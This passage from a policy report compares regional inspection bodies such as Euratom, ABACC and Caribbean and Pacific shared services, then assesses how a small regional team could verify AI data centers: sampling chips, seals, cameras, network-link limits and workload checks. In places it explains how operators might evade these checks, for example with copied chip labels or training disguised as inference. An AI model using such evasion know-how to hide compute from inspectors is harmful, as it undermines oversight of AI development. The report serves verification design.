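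As on other rosters, the experts would keep their national posts and advise governments that ask. Help given by consent can achieve a good deal. The roster supports a ten-year regional plan against illegal firearms, and Brooks (2025) reports in *Caribbean Firearms Roadmap 2025 Mid-Term Review* that outside partners have helped states destroy more than three million rounds of ammunition. The partners presumably needed no right of entry, because the governments wanted the ammunition gone. But if the commander of a badly run depot turned a roster member away, the expert would have no right to enter.

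### Euratom's inspectors

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, was founded in 1958 with six members, including Luxembourg. A European Commission legal officer describes its inspection system in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). When Euratom was founded, the United States was the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, and it insisted that buyers use its exports only for civilian purposes and be able to trace them. Governments that opened their plants to inspectors therefore got fuel in return, which a Resolution 1540 coordinator could not offer. A shared inspectorate also looked like a way to stop West Germany from building nuclear weapons.

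The Euratom Treaty is the legal basis, and it binds companies directly. An inspection works like this:

1. A company that sets up a nuclear installation declares its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. It then keeps records of its nuclear material and reports to the Commission, and its government has no right to intervene.
2. The Commission recruits the inspectors itself. It consults a government before an inspector's first visit to the country, and that single consultation covers all the same inspector's later visits.
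3. On showing proof of authority, the inspector has access "at all times" to the places, data and people needed to check the material. National officials may come along but may not cause a delay.
4. If anyone opposes the inspection, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. When delay would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order first and seek approval afterwards. The national authorities must then make sure that the inspectors get in.

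Euratom announces most visits, partly because diverting material from a power reactor is technically hard. Its inspectors made 82 visits in 2020 and 62 in 2021 unannounced or with no more than 48 hours' notice, sometimes with international inspectors. We found no recent totals for Euratom's inspectors, budget or annual inspections.

The rules on secrecy are weaker than the right of entry. In the preamble to the current regulation, which Lexaris reproduces, the Commission promises to make every effort to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The preamble also confines inspections to the treaty's purposes, so an inspector who comes to count fuel rods has no grounds to study a company's sales plans.

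When a company breaks the rules, the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits, place the plant under administration or take away its nuclear material. It has imposed penalties in eight cases, all between 1990 and 2006. Seven were warnings to sites including Dounreay and Sellafield in Britain and Cadarache in France. In the eighth, the Commission placed the German company Advanced Nuclear Fuels under administration in 1990. The company challenged this in court, and the 1993 judgment supported the Commission's power to act against past infringements as well as continuing ones.

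The lack of penalties since 2006 could mean that companies now keep better accounts, or that the Commission settles problems more quietly. All eight cases were in Britain, France, Germany or Spain, so none shows how Euratom would treat a plant in a small state. If a government breaks the rules, the Commission sets it a deadline to comply. If the government misses the deadline, the Commission can take it to the Court without the preliminary exchanges that ordinary EU cases require.

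Luxembourg and Malta each have fewer than a million people and no nuclear power plant. Both are parties to Euratom's agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (European Commission, 2025). They can rely on inspectors who gain experience at reactors and fuel factories in larger countries to check the little nuclear material they may hold. They also benefit from Euratom's use of the EU's Commission and Court, which already existed for other purposes. A group of island states that copied the Euratom treaty would still need a court able to rule within three days and police to enforce its orders.

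Euratom's system also has gaps. Inspectors look mainly for discrepancies between a company's accounts and what is in its plant. They do not routinely take the environmental samples that could reveal undeclared activities, and they have no access to material set aside for military use. The rules can also become outdated. The 2005 reporting regulation stayed in force until July 2025, and an evaluation cited by the European Commission (2025) found that it had gradually become less effective, mostly because technology and the nuclear industry had changed.

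### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, manages with far fewer permanent staff. The two countries created it by treaty in July 1991, and it began inspections the next year. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it has a secretariat of twelve, six from each country, and eleven support staff. A commission with two members from each country supervises them. The secretary and deputy swap posts every year.

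None of the inspectors works for ABACC full time. They have jobs in their own country's nuclear industry, and the agency calls them up for particular missions. Argentines inspect in Brazil and Brazilians inspect in Argentina. At the end of 2024 ABACC had 100 inspectors on its list and had used 55 of them during the year.

| ABACC's work in 2024 | In Argentina | In Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities | 50 | 25 |
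| Inspections to verify the physical inventory | 30 | 18 |
| Interim and short-notice inspections | 20 | 27 |
| Unannounced inspections | 2 | 15 |
| Visits to check a facility's design | 39 | 22 |
| Days of inspection work | 156 | 387 |

Brazil has half as many facilities as Argentina but took up more than twice as much inspection time. One reason was the transfer of used fuel from the Angra 2 power plant to dry storage, which kept inspectors there almost continuously from April to September. In all, ABACC carried out 112 inspections, not counting the design visits. It reports 119 inspections and 98 inspectors for 2025.

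The 55 inspectors averaged only about ten days of inspection each in 2024, but they work in the nuclear industry the rest of the time, which ABACC says makes them more effective. ABACC also trains them regularly, and they filled 51 places on courses and workshops in 2024. The agency recorded about 1,200 days of inspector availability, more than twice the time spent inspecting, presumably because the figure includes travel and preparation.

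An inspector from the other country's industry has the expertise to spot a false record and a national interest in doing so. But inspectors also know that colleagues from the country they are visiting may soon inspect their own workplace, so the two industries could become lenient with each other. The physical evidence ABACC collects gives it some protection against this. In 2024 its inspectors made 1,581 measurements with portable equipment, applied 1,265 seals and collected 49 samples of nuclear material for laboratory analysis.

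It is less clear what would happen after a finding of non-compliance. ABACC's powers include taking legal action, according to NTI, an American organization that works on nuclear security. But the commission that supervises the secretariat has equal numbers of members from the two countries, so it could presumably deadlock over an accusation against one of them. The secretariat found no evidence of non-compliance in 2024, and there is no publicly known case of it accusing either government. The annual report describes no penalties and gives no budget.

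ABACC is most interesting to small states because its inspectors closely resemble experts on a roster, except that a treaty gives them the right to enter the sites they inspect.

### How often treaties use institutional inspectors

Two countries that check on each other usually do so without a shared agency. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, uses an Uppsala University database to find out how common each arrangement has been. The database covers 99 mechanisms for checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015.

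Institutional inspectors work for an organization, either one created by the treaty or one that already existed. In multilateral treaties, 47.4% of the mechanisms used institutional inspectors, compared with 4.9% in bilateral treaties. In 95% of bilateral cases, the parties inspected each other.

These percentages are shares of mechanisms, and a treaty has three on average, so a treaty with an elaborate verification system counts for more than one with a single clause. The article does not give the totals behind the percentages, but they fit 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and 3 of 61 bilateral ones, where 38 and 61 add up to 99. If that is right, the bilateral figure is based on only three examples. The percentages do not measure the number of inspections or how many of the institutions were regional.

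Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of organizing mutual inspections among many countries. If each of eight states inspected the other seven, they would have 56 inspection relationships to manage, compared with two for a pair of states. A neutral body's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated. ABACC combines the two approaches. Inspectors from each country check the other's plants but report to a shared secretariat.

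Institutions also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other. This makes sense because a permanent body can maintain cameras and seals between visits. ABACC owns 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites in Argentina and Brazil.

### Dividing the work with a worldwide inspectorate

A country with regional nuclear inspectors must still admit those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the worldwide inspectorate, because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons requires members without such weapons to accept IAEA checks. The IAEA (2025) reports more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. The worldwide system makes some allowance for small countries, since states with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends many of the normal procedures.

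Members of a regional body might protect one another, so outsiders want a conclusion from a separate inspectorate, even if having two looks wasteful. The IAEA, Euratom and Euratom's members without nuclear weapons divided the work in a 1973 agreement. Companies report to Euratom, which checks their figures, keeps central accounts and sends the IAEA a monthly report on changes in the stock of nuclear material. The IAEA must consider how effective Euratom's system is, but it also makes its own measurements and observations.

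The first attempts to carry this out went badly. At plants with less sensitive material, the IAEA sent as many inspectors as Euratom did, and they watched Euratom's inspectors work. At enrichment plants and sites with plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the two organizations formed joint teams, which were supposed to save effort but led to systematic duplication and unnecessary costs.

In April 1992 the organizations agreed on the New Partnership Approach, which included the rule "one job, one person". For example, an inspector from one organization might measure a container, and both would use the result, subject to quality checks. They also share laboratory capacity and equipment, and cooperate on training. Each organization still decides what it needs to check and reaches its own conclusion.

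Coordination is still difficult when inspections are meant to be a surprise. For some random inspections, the IAEA gives only 24 to 48 hours' notice and Euratom has to take part, so Euratom keeps inspectors on standby. A small regional team with two specialists in each field would find it hard to do the same. There are also disputes about whether the IAEA may apply the one-person rule without involving Euratom. The Commission's legal officer considers this legally doubtful.

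The two inspectorates' powers also differ. In France, which has nuclear weapons, Euratom covers all civilian nuclear material, while the IAEA inspects only certain civilian installations. In the other member states, the IAEA has had broader powers to look for undeclared activities since 2004, when an additional protocol covering areas outside the Euratom Treaty took effect.

After a bad finding, Euratom can go to court, but no court has jurisdiction over a dispute between the IAEA and a state. Agreements with the IAEA provide for arbitration panels instead, and nobody has ever used one. The IAEA's governing board can, however, report a state to the UN Security Council, a source of political pressure that a regional body lacks.

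ABACC has a similar arrangement with the IAEA under a four-party agreement that took effect in 1994. Its inspectors coordinate the joint inspections, and the two agencies share cameras and measuring equipment and use common software to audit records. They held 28 technical meetings in 2024, some of them with the national authorities. That is a lot of coordination for 75 facilities, and a very small secretariat would struggle to keep up. ABACC (2026) nevertheless told a professional conference that regional systems make worldwide inspections more effective. Europe's experience before 1992 suggests that this depends on agreeing early who will do which job.

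### One aviation authority for six islands

Air safety inspectors check airlines, aircraft and crews against international standards. The Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority does this for Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, all members of the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States (OECS). All six are far below the IMF's population limit for a small state, so the authority is the most relevant example for the countries that most need to pool inspectors. No figures were found for its staff, budget or annual inspections, and the clearest evidence of its performance is an outside assessment.

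That assessment came from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which rates how well foreign authorities oversee their airlines. The Eastern Caribbean had held the top rating, Category 1, since 2007, according to Caribbean News Service. The FAA reviewed the regional authority in 2019 and made 14 key recommendations for keeping that rating. On 8 May 2020, the FAA announced that it had lowered the rating to Category 2 (FAA, 2020).

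A Category 2 rating means that either the laws are too weak to support proper oversight or the authority falls short in areas such as expertise, trained staff, record-keeping or inspection procedures. A later report, Antigua.news' *Antigua and Barbuda, OECS aims to regain top airport rating* (2024), points to the law, saying that legislation on how the authority operated was lacking and that the authority needed more freedom from direct political influence. If so, the problem was who the authority reported to, since a safety inspector who answers to a minister may hesitate to ground the minister's airline.

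The OECS's *Communiqué* (2020) records that Antigua's prime minister, Gaston Browne, chaired an online meeting of the six countries' leaders two days after the downgrade. Searchlight's *East Caribbean aviation system downgraded due to multiple deficiencies* (2020) reports that Ralph Gonsalves, then prime minister of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, blamed an oversight by the regional authority and said that the airports themselves were safe. The FAA was in fact rating the authority, not the airports. Governments that share an institution can each treat its failures as someone else's, but this authority belonged to the six governments, and only they could change its laws.

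The practical damage was modest. Airlines from the six countries could keep their existing US services but could not add new ones or sell seats jointly with American carriers. ch-aviation, an industry news service, found only two affected routes, both flown by the Antiguan airline LIAT, to Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. The limited damage may help explain why the governments took so long to fix the problem.

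Montserrat, a British territory that also belongs to the OECS, kept its Category 1 rating because Britain oversees its aviation. Relying on a large country's inspectors served it better in this case than sharing a regional body would have, though an independent state may not want to depend so heavily on another country.

Antigua News Room's *Antigua getting help to regain Category 1 status* reports that Antigua's aviation minister sought help from the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the standards. The six countries were still trying to regain the Category 1 rating in April 2024. *Not to be overlooked*, an undated editorial in Sint Maarten's Daily Herald, says LIAT's plans to expand into American territories are on hold until the rating is restored. It is unclear whether the FAA has since restored it.

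A pool can lose several key people at once. According to the same editorial, Curaçao and Sint Maarten lost their own top rating around 2010, as the Netherlands Antilles broke up, partly because the leaders of their shared aviation department had died in the Haitian earthquake while attending a conference there.

The downgrade shows that pooling can spread failure as well as expertise, because one authority's shortcomings lowered the rating of six countries. Six separate authorities, each with even fewer inspectors, might have done worse. The outside rating made the problem public, and governments that shared arms control inspectors would need a similar check on the inspectors' work.

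### Shared services in the Pacific

The Pacific islands also set up a regional aviation safety body, but it did worse. The Pacific Aviation Safety Office, founded in 2003 with eight members, got into financial trouble because demand for its services was low. Dornan and Newton Cain reviewed it and 19 other shared services in *Regional Service Delivery among Small Island Developing States of the Pacific* (2013), which they describe as the first comprehensive study of pooling in the region. A later version appeared in a journal as *Regional Service Delivery among Pacific Island Countries* (2014).

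They looked for every case in which pooling a service was a main aim, then read annual reports and evaluations and interviewed people involved in many of the schemes. They judged each scheme on whether it delivered the shared service, and did not count success at something else, such as training national staff. They acknowledge that these judgments are subjective. Eleven of the 20 services had some success, eight were mainly failures and one was too new to assess.

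The failures include plans to buy fuel and medicines in bulk that never got beyond the study stage, so "failure" often means that governments could not agree to start. Commercial ventures also did badly. Air Pacific, for instance, began as an airline for seven island governments, but some of them concluded that Fiji was getting most of the benefit and refused to put in more money.

Successful regional services usually did something that neither national governments nor companies were doing, and they avoided conflicts between members' interests. Fisheries management is the example closest to inspection. The Forum Fisheries Agency registers and monitors fishing vessels for its members more cheaply than each could alone. A smaller group of eight tuna-fishing states also limits how many days vessels may fish in members' waters. It has had trouble with its members, including Kiribati, which issued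 more fishing days than the group had allocated to it. Shared monitoring evidently did not make the government accept a limit that cost it money.

The regional audit program is also relevant because auditors read records that officials may prefer to keep private. In a very small state, an auditor may well know the person whose accounts they are reviewing. Dornan and Newton Cain found that regional audits avoided such conflicts of interest and gave governments better information than national offices could have produced. But a smaller joint audit scheme for Kiribati, Nauru and Tuvalu had mixed results, and some projects suffered because members lacked commitment.

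Dornan and Newton Cain trace many of these problems to voluntary membership. Each government must believe it gains more than it loses, and the losses include donor-funded jobs at home. The officials who hold those jobs have strong reason to resist and are well placed to do so, while the public that would benefit from a better service rarely organizes to demand it. This probably matters even more for inspection, since the inspected company or ministry will also object. The low demand for the aviation office's services supports this, because a government that expects criticism has little reason to call in inspectors if it can choose not to.

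Dependence on donors made the regional bodies less answerable to their members. On average, the services got more than 80% of their money from development partners. Some governments resisted paying even $1,000 toward a shared center for telecommunications regulation. Members of the audit program paid NZ$2,600 in fees toward a budget of NZ$3.2 million. The Forum Fisheries Agency was in a stronger position because it raised more than 35% of its income itself, mainly through schemes such as registering foreign fishing vessels.

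## What a regional team could check at an AI data center

In July 2026 Trinidad and Tobago, a CARICOM member with about 1.5 million people, signed memorandums with two American firms for AI data centers that would together use 450 megawatts of electricity. Neither has been built, and no treaty in force requires anyone to inspect AI data centers. If states agreed to inspections, a regional team could confirm that a data center matched its declaration, sample its chips, and maintain seals and cameras, mostly with equipment that exists today. Neither a regional team nor a large state could reliably tell what the chips had computed, because the methods for that are still designs and small experiments.

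### Trinidad and Tobago's plans

Ernst & Young intends to develop the larger project, a 300-megawatt data center, with partners. Hummingbird AI Holdings of Florida proposed the other, at 150 megawatts. Gibbs (2026), in *Trinidad and Tobago signs deals with U.S. companies for data centers*, dates both memorandums to 10 July and calls them the first of their kind with a Caribbean country. But Guyana, also a CARICOM member, had already signed one with the American chip company Cerebras for a data center of up to 100 megawatts, according to Guyana Times' *Guyana, Cerebras sign MoU to build AI data centre at Wales*.

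A memorandum of this kind commits the parties only to studying a project. The responsible minister, Dominic Smith, said that the memorandums are "not final project approvals" (Ramdeo, *Govt says AI Data Centre concerns will be addressed*). Hummingbird hopes to start commercial operations in early 2028 and might later expand to 500 megawatts. The Ernst & Young project is at an earlier stage. By late July nobody had publicly named its developer, financier, operator or main customer (Trinidad Guardian, *About those AI data centres*, 2026). At least one of the projects could go to the Point Lisas industrial estate, with construction starting within months of a final deal (Trinidad Guardian, *US Embassy official*, 2026). No news of a final deal has turned up since.

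These plans are separate from the country's five existing data centers, as counted in DevTelecoms' *Trinidad and Tobago signs MoUs to develop AI-ready data centres*. The ministry confirmed in the Trinidad Guardian's *Govt confirms that Tier 4 data centre under construction* (2026) that the government is also building its own data center to the Tier 4 standard, which measures reliability rather than AI capacity. Two days earlier, the Trinidad Guardian's *Major data centre already in works in T&T but location a secret* (2026) had reported that the government would not disclose its location. The government may have good security reasons for this, but an inspection team would need a list of data center addresses before it could start work.

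*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in AI data centers, draw about 130 megawatts. At that rate, Hummingbird's first phase could run about 115,000 of them and Ernst & Young's center about 230,000. The real numbers would probably be lower, since cooling uses some of the power and newer chips each draw more.

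### Six tasks for an inspector

Governments have not agreed to AI inspections, but researchers have drafted many rules for them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them, and seven of the eight include on-site inspectors. Most of this work is about rivals such as the United States and China. A small host state (the state where a data center is located) would be involved because companies from either country could put their chips there.

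An inspector's tasks range from reading an electricity meter to reconstructing a computation. No small state has tried these tasks at an AI data center, and no international inspectorate for AI exists, so the last three columns of this table are informed guesses.

| Task | Equipment and access | National official | Regional team | International inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the site and power supply | Building plans, meter readings, a tour of the site | Yes | Yes | Yes |
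| Count chips against the declaration | List of chips and their positions, entry to the server halls | Yes, with training | Yes | Yes |
| Check serial numbers and seals | Shipping records, seals, secure chip identifiers | In part | Yes for seals, in part for identifiers | Yes, with the chipmakers' help |
| Maintain cameras | Cameras in sealed housings, storage, regular entry | In part | Yes | Yes |
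| Inspect network links | Wiring plans, switch settings, a network engineer | Unlikely | Yes, if someone else sets the limits | Yes |
| Verify workloads | Detailed records, sensors or network taps, trusted computers | No | No | Not yet |

### The site and its power supply

An inspector first compares the declared plans with the buildings, cooling plant, transformers and backup generators. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of visiting nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms. Trinidad and Tobago could still do this, because the first visit could take place before the concrete is poured. In a finished building, inspectors would have to search for any rooms left out of the plans.

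The electricity meter provides a rough check on the number of chips. Suppose a declaration lists 100,000 H100s, which should draw about 130 megawatts, but the servers are using 160. The extra 30 megawatts could power about 23,000 more chips, but it could also have an innocent cause, such as ordinary servers in the same hall. Scher and Thiergart therefore rate the method's feasibility as only medium and note that it works poorly where a center mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

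An electrical engineer from the national utility or its regulator could do most of this work. The engineer would need plans and meter data from the company that runs the center, and some training in how much power AI servers normally draw.

Undeclared sites are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. They cite a search of public sources by the research group Epoch AI that located large facilities housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Undeclared sites may be easier to find on small islands, because a small electricity company would be unlikely to overlook a new customer drawing 10 megawatts, unless the operator generated its own power.

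### Counting chips by sampling

If checking a chip takes five minutes, one person would need about six working years to check all 115,000 chips in a center like Hummingbird's. Scher and Thiergart propose checking a random sample instead. The operator declares every chip and its position, then inspectors pick entries at random and check in person whether those chips are there.

If 1% of a large declared stock is missing, each chip in the sample has a 99% chance of being present. The chance that all n chips in the sample are present is 0.99^n. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, the inspectors need 0.99^n to be no more than 0.05, so

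n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

They have to sample 299 chips, which takes about 25 inspector-hours at five minutes each. Two inspectors could finish in two days. The size of the stock hardly affects the answer, so a small team can sample a huge data center about as quickly as a modest one. The share of missing chips that the team wants to detect makes far more difference:

| Share missing | Chips missing out of 115,000 | Chips to sample | Inspector-hours |
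|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,750 | 59 | 5 |
| 1% | 1,150 | 299 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 115 | 2,995 | 250 |

Scher and Thiergart worry that operators could link several groups of about 5,000 chips to train one large AI model. A 1% loss at one center, or 1,150 chips, is well below the size of a group, but someone who removed 1% of the chips from each of five such centers would have enough for one.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose chips one at a time from the whole list. A typical H100 server holds eight chips, so checking every chip in 38 servers covers 304 chips. But if someone has removed whole servers, this amounts to only 38 independent checks, and the chance of noticing a 1% loss falls from 95% to about 32%. Inspectors must also keep their choices secret until the day of the inspection, or the operator could move chips into the places they plan to check.

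The check may take longer than five minutes, because a technician may have to shut down a server and slide it out of its rack to read the label on a chip, which costs the operator money. Software can report serial numbers without a shutdown, but then the inspector has to trust the operator's computer. A missing chip does not prove a violation, because it may have broken or been sent away for repair. The team would therefore also need the repair records.

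Sampling from the declared list cannot reveal extra chips in the hall. To find those, inspectors have to choose rack positions at random and check whether the chips there are on the list. Even a perfect count of the building would not reveal undeclared chips elsewhere or show what any of the chips had computed.

A trained national official could count the chips, so the main reason to involve a regional team is credibility. The Trinidadian government hopes the two data centers and a steel plant will bring as much as US$5 billion in investment, according to the state broadcaster TTT (*Government Signs Three MOUs For Potential US$5 Billion Investment*). Other countries might not fully trust its officials to report that a major investor's chips had disappeared. A visiting inspector would need a legal right of entry, as at any other site.

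Researchers broadly agree that counting is feasible now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", though it takes a lot of labor and leaves gaps between visits. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report says in-person counts and cameras could start almost immediately. MIRI, the research institute that produced the report, argues for international limits on AI, so it has an interest in showing that verification would work, but this claim seems modest.

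### Serial numbers, seals and cameras

Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat, who could presumably put a copied label on a cheaper chip. A secret key stored inside the chip would be harder to fake. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. H100s already contain such a key, but it is unclear how well the chip protects it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart expected a robust version to take one to three years.

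Security features built into chips warrant caution. Baker and colleagues recount that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules, although it had a high security certification. A regional team could send the random numbers and record the answers, but it would have to rely on the manufacturer, or on specialists in a larger country, to judge whether the answers meant anything.

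Seals are simpler. An inspector fixes a numbered seal across a server's case, photographs it, and checks on the next visit that the seal is undamaged and has not been replaced. ABACC's inspectors apply more than a thousand seals a year while holding other jobs, so this is a reasonable task for people on a roster. At a data center, technicians would break many seals simply by opening servers to replace faulty parts. The team would have to match each broken seal to a repair record, and preferably to camera footage.

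Data centers already have security cameras, but the operator controls them. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to install their own cameras, aimed at the chips, to show whether anyone adds, removes or alters chips. They thought this could be ready in under a year. Inspectors could also watch the entrances through which equipment passes, as they did under the START nuclear treaty. A technician would have to visit regularly to check the camera housings for tampering, collect recordings and replace failed units.

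Repairing cameras may be the task that suits a regional team best. If a camera fails in Trinidad, a technician from Barbados could be there within a day or two, while a worldwide body might need longer to send someone. Speed matters because chips could leave the building unrecorded while the camera is down.

Cameras also reduce the number of inspectors a team needs. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for continuous on-site verification of how operators use their chips. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. An inspector who works 200 eight-hour days a year covers 1,600 of those hours, so a single post requires about 5.5 inspectors, more than half of a ten-person regional pool.

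### Network links

Chips that train a large AI model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data, while those that answer customers' questions with a finished model need to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to limit what a data center can do. The operator could arrange its chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links outside it. The groups could still serve customers, but they could not efficiently train a large model together.

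A network engineer would trace the cables leaving a group, compare them with the declared wiring plan and check that the equipment between groups cannot exceed the permitted speed. The engineer could then seal the unused sockets and use cameras to see whether anyone adds a cable. None of this requires access to the operator's code or the model, which should make it easier for companies to accept.

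Few small governments employ someone with these skills, although a telecommunications regulator might. A regional team could share one or two such engineers. The team would be less able to decide how slow the links must be, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication. An international body would probably have to set and revise the limit. A data center with permission to train large models could not work under such a limit, so inspectors there would need another way to check how it is used.

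### What the chips computed

Workload verification means checking what a data center's chips have computed, rather than counting the chips. A company trains an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, and then runs the finished model for customers, which is called inference. The same chips can do both, so a center that declares only inference could pass every chip count while secretly training a model that an agreement forbids.

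Inspectors have to find out whether the declared work happened as described and whether the chips did anything else. For declared training, the operator would keep the code, the data and copies of the weights saved at intervals. It would also give the inspectors a hash of each record, which is a short code calculated from the file. If someone altered the file, the hash would no longer match. Later the inspectors would pick a stretch of the training at random and run it again on a computer that both sides trust.

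*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar procedure for customers who want to check an AI company's work. Matching hashes show that nobody has changed the recorded data. The recalculated numbers only have to agree with the recorded ones within a set tolerance, because different hardware and software can give slightly different results. Several computers can share the job, each checking separate blocks of work.

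The sampling arithmetic is the same as for chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreported 0.1% of its records. But an operator might forge a record that passes when inspectors re-run only parts of it. Baker and colleagues list detecting such forgeries among the unsolved research problems.

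To find undeclared work, inspectors could subtract the chip-hours that the declared jobs needed from the center's total. A center with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspectors can account for 97% of them, the remaining 3% equals 3,000 chips running all month. Whether that is acceptable depends on what someone could train with 3,000 chips, and they could train more capable models as training becomes more efficient. For that reason, Baker and colleagues think such methods suit the early years of an agreement.

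### Hardware that watches the chips

Inspectors could check the operator's records against evidence from separate devices. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device that would sit on the links between a data center and the outside world. It would calculate hashes of all the traffic and send only those to the inspectors. An optical splitter would let the operator read everything the inspectors receive, so neither side would need to trust the other's processor. If the inspectors later challenged a hash, the operator would have to produce the original data for a secure facility to check.

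Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A working device would make it hard to smuggle out the results of secret work, but would not directly prevent the work. It would also depend on physical monitoring of the building, since a hidden cable or radio link would bypass it. A regional team could provide the seals, cameras and site visits that would still be needed.

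Power use is another source of evidence. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program learned the pattern of the declared work (idling, reading prompts and generating text) and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When short bursts of training alternated with inference, the program caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

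This is a strong result for a cheap sensor, but the experiment was small. The test model had 168 million weights, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading commercial model, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise to evade the detector. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 115,000 monitored chips would produce about 13,000 false alarms an hour. An estimate based on a single alarm could be far off, but even 130 an hour would overwhelm a regional team.

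The method depends on a clean recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training. It showed no sign of a fault and still flagged ordinary training when Kimpson tested it. Whoever supervises the recording therefore has to be sure what the chip is running without relying on the sensor.

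Expanding checks from one chip to a whole data center would also take a lot of manufacturing. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might need a sensor or network tap for every AI chip in the world's data centers, so millions would have to be made and installed. Using one per server rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

There are also few people to develop these systems. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley, California, attended by about 40 people from companies, universities and non-profit groups. They largely agreed on a first system to build, which combines add-on devices in the data center with a closed computing facility for checking the evidence. They had not yet built the demonstrations, and Cankaya complains of a shortage of talent and money. A regional team would recruit from the same small field.

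Interviews and whistleblower programs need no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider them among the methods that states could introduce soonest, but are unsure how well these methods would work. A regional team could run a confidential reporting line, and a technician might well use it to report an undeclared server hall. But the people who know what a model is for would mostly work for its developer, probably in another country, and the technicians in Trinidad might not know what the chips were computing.

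### Why operators worry about inspectors

To repeat part of a training run, inspectors need a computer that holds the company's model weights, code and data. The weights may have cost a fortune to produce, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. For a center that serves the public, the records would include what customers typed, which might be medical details or business plans. Network taps are useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the operator shares the keys. Baker and colleagues also warn that a tap or sensor could contain hidden parts for spying or sabotage.

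Baker and colleagues suggest a closed computing facility where the inspectors would supply and secure the computers. The operator's side would control the surrounding space, block wires and radio signals, and search people on their way out, so that only the agreed result could leave. Inspectors might learn that a training run matched its declaration without seeing the model's weights. Having each side guard against the other is expensive, and Baker and colleagues list building such facilities as work still to be done.

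A small host state would find it especially hard to persuade an operator to give a regional team access to model weights. The operator would have to believe that the team could protect secrets that foreign intelligence services want to steal, and its home government might object too. It would be safer for the team to avoid the weights altogether. The team can count chips and check seals and wiring without them, though the operator may still want to hide the layout of its server halls.

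### Where pooling would help

Pooling would help most with seals, cameras and network links, because each needs a specialist whom one small country could not keep busy. It would help less with the site visit and the count, which a national official could learn to do. Inspectors would also gain less experience from pooling than they would in a region where every member has a facility. The three data centers proposed in these memorandums are in two CARICOM countries, so a shared inspector would see three sites, while one employed by Trinidad and Tobago alone would see two.

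Sharing specialists would not make it possible to verify workloads, because the United States and China have no proven method that Caribbean inspectors could learn. A regional team could still install and maintain devices designed by others, once those devices exist.

A regional team could also confirm that chips are switched off. Under the 2025 draft treaty, an operator would have to power down any chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. Operators would strongly object, as would a government counting on the investment, but the check needs only power readings, cameras and occasional visits. According to Scher and Thiergart, an even simpler sign that chips are out of use is that they have been taken out of the racks and stacked on a table.

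## Authority, staff and money for a regional AI inspection team

Eight small states could share a ten-person team to inspect AI data centers for about $1 million a year in salaries, if they paid the team at the same rates as existing arms control inspectors. The states would find it harder to agree on who can order an inspection and who can withhold the team's report. A roster of specialists whom the host state calls in would be the quickest arrangement to set up, but it leaves both decisions to a government that wants data center investment. No regional body appears to inspect AI data centers today. Southeast Asia has gone furthest toward a regional AI safety body, but has agreed only to a voluntary network with no inspection powers.

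### Who sends the inspectors

Suppose the electricity meter at a data center in Trinidad shows 30 megawatts more than the declared chips should need.

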